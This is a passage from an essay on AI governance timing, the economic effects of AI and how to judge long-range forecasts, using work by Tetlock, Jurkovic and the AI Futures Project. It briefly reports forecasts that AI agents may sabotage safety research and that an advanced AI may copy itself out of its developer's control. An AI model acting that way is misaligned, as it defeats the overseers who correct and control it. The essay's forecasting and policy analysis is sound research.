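California's law shows that a binding rule can pass quickly if it requires little. The accord requires more and was agreed sooner, but it has no enforcement, which can be a serious weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Their Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies' public conduct against an earlier set of pledges from 2023. The companies averaged about 50% overall and 17% on protecting model weights from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but they had no duty to report, so outsiders couldn't check.

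Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and that audits must be mandatory. Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The accord could make a later law easier to implement, because if the companies hire auditors now, a future regulator won't have to wait for an auditing profession to develop. It could also weaken the case for legislating, since the government can cite it as evidence that companies are already taking responsibility.

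Shocks can also produce binding rules quickly. Congress passed a law on airport security within ten weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It gave a new agency one year to replace the private companies that screened passengers, and the agency met the deadline at more than 400 airports. Screening all checked baggage took longer, and Congress gave extra time to some airports that couldn't install the machines. Even with unusual political agreement and ample money, building the capacity to carry out the law took longer than passing it.

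Governments can act faster still if they already have the power they need. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to restrict it. No legislature could have passed a new law in that time. This is a good reason to include emergency powers in a bill whose other measures will take 18 months.

### GDP, young workers and software

Economic change doesn't need a vote, but it has been slow to appear in the statistics. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the US economy without the boom in building data centres. He estimated that construction and equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3%, a small effect for such a large investment, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the rise in share prices that came with the boom, which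 encouraged people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

These figures measure spending, not the usefulness of AI. Building a data centre would have added the same amount even if it then sat idle. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large". In the model, most of the effect would reverse if the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, whereas a real gain in productivity could last.

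In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for productivity gains. They found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it little or not at all. They judged AI's effect on productivity to be small so far, and thought the recent US improvement probably had causes that predated generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June, so it does not cover the stronger models of the autumn.

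Studies of young workers' jobs seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is relative, so it could mean that employment in the exposed jobs fell by 19% while employment in the comparison group stayed flat, or that it stayed flat while employment in the comparison group grew by 23%.

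The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Jobseekers would notice a cut in hiring long before it showed in the number of staff. For example, an employer with 100 staff who normally replaces the ten who leave each year could cut hiring by 30% and still have 97 staff a year later.

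A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so a study that only compares hiring before and after that year can't separate their effects. The French and American comparisons between occupations handle this better, but they can still be biased if the occupations exposed to AI, such as software, were also the most sensitive to interest rates. The evidence is consistent with a modest effect on new entrants in some occupations, but it doesn't show a general loss of jobs.

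In ordinary work, AI has advanced furthest in software, but even there much of the gain disappears before it reaches users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But developers who have to double a count can split their work into smaller pieces, so this number may overstate the gain.

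MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases could arise if, for example, writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and approving. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) would then cut the total work to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so the team could release 30% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more.

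### The argument that adoption limits AI's effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general argument from observations like these. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI capabilities improve quickly.

A new AI method affects the economy through a series of steps. Researchers invent the method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own pace, and most of the economic gain comes at the end.

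Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. A hospital can't rely on a tool just because it did well on a benchmark. One widely used system for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Buyers and regulators therefore demand evidence from real use, which takes time to collect.

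Organisations change slowly even when safety isn't at stake. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, so the productivity gains took decades. The fourth premise is that developers of many products have to learn from real-world use. Companies could improve driverless cars only by putting more cars on more roads, and expanding faster would have risked more crashes. If all four premises hold, society should have time to adapt, and much human work will shift towards supervising AI.

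The evidence from 2026 fits this well. AI capabilities grew faster than almost anyone had forecast, while the measured effects on productivity and employment stayed small. But the AI Futures Project, which expects far faster change, also expects the first large effects to appear inside AI companies, so the small measured effects are weaker support than they seem.

Those companies are the biggest problem for the argument. A developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without persuading outside customers or getting a regulator's approval. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before covers work at a single company. If AI research leads to much more capable systems, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't prevent that. AI can also produce important research results with few users. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes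 problem without any change in how universities work.

Criminals also don't need an organisation's approval to use a model, and their victims needn't have adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that society should rely on defences outside the model, such as better software security, rather than on keeping models away from people. But the organisations that run those defences face the same obstacles to adoption as everyone else. For example, the flaws that AI finds in open-source software are fixed slowly.

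Other critics question whether the electricity comparison will hold. An AI system that can use the same email, documents and software as an office worker may need much less reorganisation than an electric motor did, and new firms can build their work around AI from the start while older ones adapt. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue partly supports this view. The software figures so far count against it, because developers adopted AI early and their releases rose much less than their coding.

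In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. They also objected to using user counts as evidence of fast adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using reasoning models on a given day, so many people counted as adopters weren't using AI's most capable form.

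Two months later, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one. That point is a concession that the adoption argument doesn't cover every route to a large effect. The two sides still disagree about how likely strong AGI is to arrive soon and how much real-world experience it would need before it could do most human work.

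For safety planning, the adoption argument is most useful for risks that grow with use, such as overreliance on AI in hospitals or the loss of entry-level jobs. It gives little reassurance about risks that a few people can create. For those risks, AI's effect on GDP is the wrong measure for deciding when a government should hire evaluators.

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology. Early on, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to choose the right rules. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. To show how badly people foresee harms, he recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

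Both halves of the dilemma apply to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The negotiators added one after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. If the EU had enacted the proposal immediately, the law would have largely missed the most important AI systems of the next few years, so some of the delay was useful. But by the time the high-risk duties were due, companies had built products and business plans and had strong reasons to ask for more time. Automated AI research may become hard to restrict for the same reason, since Anthropic has already made it central to the plan it is offering investors.

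The International AI Safety Report, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in full in January 2025, describes a closely related "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance so suddenly that officials have to decide how to respond to a risk before they have much scientific evidence about it. Measures based on weak evidence may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make some harms impossible to prevent.

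Collingridge's dilemma is mainly about power, because dependence on a technology makes it harder to control. The evidence dilemma can arise before anyone depends on the technology. A model that helped people make a pathogen could cause a disaster within weeks of its release, before any industry had formed around it, and clear evidence of the danger would come only with the disaster.

Collingridge advised choosing measures that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. The International AI Safety Report points to early-warning systems and rules that make developers provide evidence of safety before release. Legislators can combine these ideas by creating a legal power early and specifying what evidence will trigger it. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act follow this approach. However, a broad power to halt models could be misused, so companies would need a quick way to challenge an order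 in court.

Governments can also start building capacity before they agree on rules. Evaluators, auditors and technical standards would be useful under almost any AI law. They cost little compared with a mistaken ban or a missed danger, so under the cost-loss rule even a modest chance of needing them soon would justify the expense. The EU requested its standards more than a year before it enacted the AI Act, but the request still came too late.

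## Inferring slow change from short-run forecasts

A government that hires evaluators before it has an AI law is acting on a forecast, and someone has to decide whose forecast to use. People with good recent records are the obvious choice. The argument for trusting them about institutions as well as models goes like this:

1. Some people forecast AI progress accurately over a few months.
2. People who forecast well over months also forecast well over years.
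3. What AI can do determines what happens to laws, organisations and economies.
4. So these people's views on structural change deserve about as much trust as their views on next year's models.

The claim about short-run accuracy is partly true. AI Digest's respondents came close on several benchmarks for 2025, although one of the best scorers then badly underestimated progress in 2026. The rest of the argument holds only if forecasting skill carries over both to longer horizons and to institutional change.

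### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Few people have scored forecasts over decades. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

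The researchers chose nuclear and border questions to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, since both subjects change slowly and have well-known causes. Within 25 years, the answer was "yes" for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions. The researchers compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, and the other predicted the true average rate of change for every country, which nobody could have known in advance.

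| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, non-specialists | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong, specialists | 23% | 24% |
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong, non-specialists | 45% | 27% |
| Rise in Brier score for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation easily beat both rules at 10 and 25 years, and also beat well-educated non-specialists. On borders, both groups beat the average-rate rule, but the specialists did no better than the non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind a bomb is much better defined than the causes of secession. The answers to a few questions may be enough to reproduce the nuclear specialists' forecasts, such as whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether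 allies or sanctions could change its mind.

The nuclear specialists' advantage did not disappear at longer horizons, which is some evidence that skill lasts, but it doesn't show that skill carries over to a new subject. Someone who forecasts AI models well and then predicts legislation is closer to the non-specialists in this study. Superforecasters who turned from geopolitics to AI did worse than AI experts. New laws also seem more like border changes than bomb programmes, since laws and borders both depend on bargaining between people who can change their minds.

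Even the nuclear result rests on little evidence. Only 15 specialists took part over the two years, and they spent about a minute on each country. The main test treated 126 average scores, one for each of the 42 questions at each of the three horizons, as separate observations. But the three forecasts for a country depend on the same history, and all five "yes" answers came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan tested its bombs within weeks of India in 1998, so if India had decided differently, three of the five answers might have been "no".

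The participants' forecasts of nuclear war show how one event can reverse a ranking. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years, and the other participants gave 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had started before 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We can't rerun history to find out which group judged the risk correctly. The specialists' better record made no difference for the longest horizons, because both groups put the chance of nuclear war at about 30% over 50 years and 40% over 100.

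Some errors in long-range forecasts are arithmetical and can be found immediately. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A steady 10% chance every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Most participants who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than the formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

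### How little 38 results can show

The 2022 tournament found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their views on long-run risk. That test had less information than the number 38 suggests, because one mistaken belief can spoil many answers. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions provide as much information about a forecaster's average error as this number of independent ones:

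effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors on 38 questions have an average correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent questions is 38/(1 + 37 × 0.3), or about 3. The 0.3 is illustrative. Errors about AI benchmarks are probably more strongly correlated than that, while errors about hydrogen prices and bioweapons may be hardly correlated at all.

| Number of questions | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
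|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 38 | 38 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Adding more questions of the same type soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. To learn more about a forecaster, researchers need questions whose outcomes have different causes, or results from several periods.

The AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic has published forecasts for the period up to July 2027. They include a 60% chance of the costliest cyberattack in history, a 30% chance that someone will catch AI agents substantially sabotaging safety research, and a 25% chance of public reports that an advanced AI has copied itself out of its developer's control without being told to. Jurkovic notes that the forecasts are correlated, so scoring them separately "isn't quite the right way" to judge them.

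Forecasters who read the same evidence can make the same mistake. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their dates for advanced AI around the same time, after METR's November report on Anthropic. Their new agreement partly reflects that one report, so a planner shouldn't count each revision as separate confirmation.

Jurkovic's own date shows how much a forecast can move. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a post from 2024, gave a median of the end of 2027 for AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029, because the forecasts for 2025 had been too high and AI's effects had been smaller than expected. In November he moved it back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. Revising the date as evidence came in was reasonable, but a date that can move by two years in nine months is a poor basis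 for planning a five-year programme.

Forecasters of structural change get far fewer chances to correct themselves than people who predict benchmark scores. If Congress passed or rejected one major AI law every two years, a forecaster would need 40 years to collect 20 results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. It also warned that a statistic that is reliable today may no longer be reliable when a forecast comes due. A commenter on the essay *Broad Timelines* raised a similar problem with a milestone in which half of all people become "permanently unemployable", because nobody has a clear way to tell those people from the merely unemployed.

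The answers to long-range questions can also depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier, the second date had been 2164. The RAND team attributes the later date partly to deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the answers should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view that a forecaster's track record could validate.

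### Thresholds, bottlenecks and political choices

A forecaster who is right about AI capabilities can still be wrong about how governments will respond to them. Jurkovic's 2024 post described a scenario in which AI agents were competently doing multi-day coding tasks by the end of 2026, which is close to what happened. In the same scenario, the US government locked down the leading companies late that year, with oversight bordering on nationalisation. By early December 2026 the government had instead agreed a voluntary accord with them. Jurkovic offered the scenario as one possible course of events, not as a forecast with a probability, but someone who trusted all of it because the technical part was good would have been badly misled about the government's response.

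Laws change when support reaches a threshold. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or losing control of AI. That number has doubled about every five and a half months, and if the trend continued, all 535 members would have discussed these topics within 21 months. But the post counts only about three members who push for safety even when it hurts or isolates them. Most bills also need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so support could triple from 15 senators to 45 without changing the law, and another 15 could then change it suddenly.

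Bottlenecks also weaken the connection between a model's capability and its effect. In software, a large rise in coding led to a much smaller rise in releases. A small change in an approval process can matter more than a large improvement in the model. Forecasters have to know what limits the whole process, which a model's test scores don't show.

Some outcomes depend on a single politician. In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down quickly, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that in September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on such kill switches, among other measures. AI had become much more capable in between, which may well have influenced the order, but nobody could have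 derived the veto or the date of the order from a capabilities index.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast of structural change can also alter what it predicts. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a power grid next year if nobody prepares. A well-known forecaster publishes a probability *p*, and the operators' response cuts the true chance to 0.6 × (1 − *p*).

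| Published forecast | True chance after the response | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 0.31 |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.23 |

The forecaster gets a better score for publishing 37.5%, which matches the true chance of an attack after the response. Publishing 60% makes the attack less likely and prevents more harm, but it looks like exaggeration afterwards. The forecaster should therefore give both the chance if nobody responds and the chance after the expected response.

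Jurkovic gives dates "without any slowdown interventions", so a pause would not refute them. In a comment on the 2024 post, Jurkovic had put the median for superintelligence at around mid-2029, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. Readers need to know which type of date they have, because a company planning its security needs the date without a slowdown, while an investor may care more about the date that allows for one.

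Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If a prediction of imminent superintelligence leads investors to buy more chips, or makes a government fear losing a race, it could make superintelligence arrive sooner. Planners therefore can't assume that every published warning makes people safer.

### Scoring forecasts whose condition never occurs

A forecast of what happens without a slowdown is conditional, so it is usually cancelled if a slowdown occurs. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters still do best by giving their true beliefs, as long as they can't influence whether the condition is met. But if they think it has a 2% chance of being met, they have little reason to work hard on an answer that will probably never be scored.

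It helps to ask forecasters what they expect both if a policy passes and if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a major AI incident next year if Congress passes a pause, and 15% if it does not. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored, so the score can't test the claim that a pause would cut the risk by ten percentage points. Researchers can sometimes learn more by asking the same question about many places. If ten states consider an audit law and three pass it, researchers can score the "if passed" forecasts in those three states and the "if not passed" forecasts in the other seven.

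Splitting a forecast into parts can reveal disagreements that don't show in the final number. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, one forecaster in 1997 gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and, if it does, a 90% chance of having nuclear weapons. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of having the weapons. Both forecasts imply an 18% chance that it survives and has the weapons. The government survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each forecaster would have scored 0.01 on one part and 0.64 on the other. If it had collapsed in 2000, nobody could have scored their forecasts about the weapons.

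*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle. Top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements, so researchers can score the answers immediately. The method encourages people to think about what a well-informed colleague would conclude, but it also rewards them for sharing any mistake the whole group makes. The paper argues that better judgements would be very valuable even if the gains extended only one to five years ahead.

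### Early indicators and conditional trees

Another remedy is to look for events in the next few years that should change people's long-run views. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build small networks of such events. Each branch shows how the chance of a distant outcome would change if a nearer event happened.

A good indicator has to be reasonably likely as well as dramatic. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100:

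| Indicator | Chance it occurs by 2030 | Catastrophe forecast if it occurs | If it does not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely but moderate | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 4 points |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 2% | 50% | 4.1% | 1.8 points |

In each row, the two possible later forecasts must average 5% when weighted by their probabilities, because someone who expects, on balance, to become more worried should already be more worried.

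The researchers collected 75 questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and a few superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average tree question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites. Metaculus now hosts the four most informative questions alongside the question about 2100.

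That is a good result for a method of finding questions, but it measures how much eight people expected to change their minds. It can't show that the indicators predict a catastrophe. If the superforecasters misunderstood how an AI catastrophe would happen, they could have chosen the wrong indicators and still rated them highly.

The questions that would change people's minds also differ between camps. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group cared most about evidence on whether developers can align AI systems, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. The groups' estimates of the risk by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to one of the most useful short-term questions to close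 only about one point of that gap.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly moved either side. This may be partly because people divide the problem up differently. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* warns that asking everyone the same conditional questions can miss this, because a question central to one person's reasoning may play no part in another's.

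### Scheduled updates and scenarios

With regular updates, forecasters revisit their views even when there is no spectacular news. The AI Futures Project planned to revise its dates every quarter. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

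The update lists its reasons, so readers can see which assumptions changed. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time for METR time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and had reduced the 80% METR time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. The second change by itself moves the forecast about six months earlier at the new doubling time. All the listed reasons involve METR time horizons, so a flaw in that measure would affect the whole revision. Surprises can also come between quarterly updates, and in November the project published an extra one after METR's report on Anthropic.

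Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves, or AI automating more than half of AI research. That is sensible, provided people also agree in advance how to measure the trigger. "Half of AI research" could mean half the hours, half the experiments or half the useful ideas. Sarma and colleagues also match decisions to different kinds of evidence. Governments can adjust workforce policy after they see effects on jobs, but security measures have to be based on capabilities.

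Scenario exercises depend less on any one date. Sarma and colleagues compare them with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Even if the scenario never happens, a good exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the authority to give an order. There is little evidence yet on whether such exercises improve decisions about AI.

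A detailed story can also feel more likely than it is. If a scenario contains ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten will happen is about 11%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used trends and wargames to write *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In a note added seven months later, they clarified that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. A planner who treated 2027 as the median would have thought they expected AGI sooner than they did.

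### Work that pays off within a year

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that most people working on AI safety outside technical research have chosen projects that will produce results too late. Jurkovic expects that, without a slowdown, AI will probably automate much of AI research in 2027, and gives a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence. In many of those futures, Jurkovic argues, avoiding a catastrophe would take a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months.

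Jurkovic therefore recommends persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, and lobbying California for a law or an executive order. In Jurkovic's view, lobbying Washington would become worthwhile after an incident about ten times as severe as an attack by AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Jurkovic also wants outside technical researchers to measure AI progress, the automation of research and how companies use their computing power, since a pause would need such measurements. The recommendations also include having some people keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

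This work could have lasting benefits even if the forecast dates are wrong. Jurkovic argues that companies can practise small pauses and ways of verifying them, which would make a large pause easier later. Some of this work is also being done by few people. Moses cites Jurkovic's estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California.

The timetable in California looks difficult, however. Moses explains that the state's new laws usually take effect the following January. To act within 6 to 12 months, its politicians would need a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause, a measure attached to the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor would be in office for most of that period. The state's audit laws are on a slower schedule, with criteria for voluntary auditors due in May 2027 and a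 compulsory register of auditors starting in 2029.

Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argues that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe overemphasise plans that help if AGI arrives within ten years, at the expense of plans that help if it takes longer. Trained evaluators would be useful whatever the timeline, but a regulator that opens in 2029 can't help if AGI arrives in 2027. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of this preparation may come too late if the earliest forecasts are right, and they treat that as a reason to hurry.

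An intermediate view is that early arrival of AGI can deserve the most attention even if it isn't the most likely case. *The Game Board has been Flipped* argues that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could justify making that scenario a top priority, because preparing for it often takes little away from longer-term plans. In Patel's debate, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at 20%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that society needs a workable plan either way.

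### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive either in 12 months or in five years. A planner divides a fixed budget between an agreement among companies to slow down, which takes nine months to reach, and a regulator with trained staff, which takes three years to set up.

If the whole budget goes to the agreement, it is worth 10 in the early case and 2 in the late one, by which time it will probably have lapsed. A fully funded regulator is worth 10 in the late case and nothing in the early one. Returns diminish with the square root of spending, so half the budget buys 71% of a measure's value. If *p* is the probability of early arrival and *x* is the agreement's share of the budget, the expected value is

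*V* = [10*p* + 2(1 − *p*)]√*x* + 10(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*)

If *F* is the number that multiplies √*x* and *S* is the number that multiplies √(1 − *x*), the best share is *x* = *F*²/(*F*² + *S*²). The table gives this share for the original example and for two versions with different timing.

| Chance of early arrival | Original example | Agreement takes 15 months | Regulator takes 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
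| 10% | 9% | 4% | 7% |
| 30% | 28% | 4% | 16% |
| 50% | 59% | 4% | 26% |
| 70% | 87% | 4% | 37% |

The probability of early arrival matters a lot in the original example, but the delivery dates can matter more. If that probability is 50%, a six-month delay to the agreement cuts its best share from 59% to 4%, because it would then be too late for the case it was meant to cover. Anyone funding work for short timelines should therefore question the project's schedule at least as closely as the AI forecast.

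In the original example, an even split comes within 12% of the best possible result at every probability in the table. Putting the whole budget into one measure is much riskier. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, spending it all on the agreement gives an expected value of 2.8, compared with 9.4 for the best mix. The planner can avoid the worst mistakes without precise forecasts.

The advantage of mixing depends partly on assuming diminishing returns. A campaign that wins half the votes it needs may achieve nothing, so a small organisation could do better by concentrating on one measure while others work on the rest. The planner could also work on the agreement first and the regulator second. In the original example, the whole first year's effort could go to the agreement, and if dangerous AI hadn't arrived by then, work on the regulator could begin and still finish a year before the late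 date. This plan fails if hiring and standards take two years longer than expected, or if the late case is three years away instead of five.
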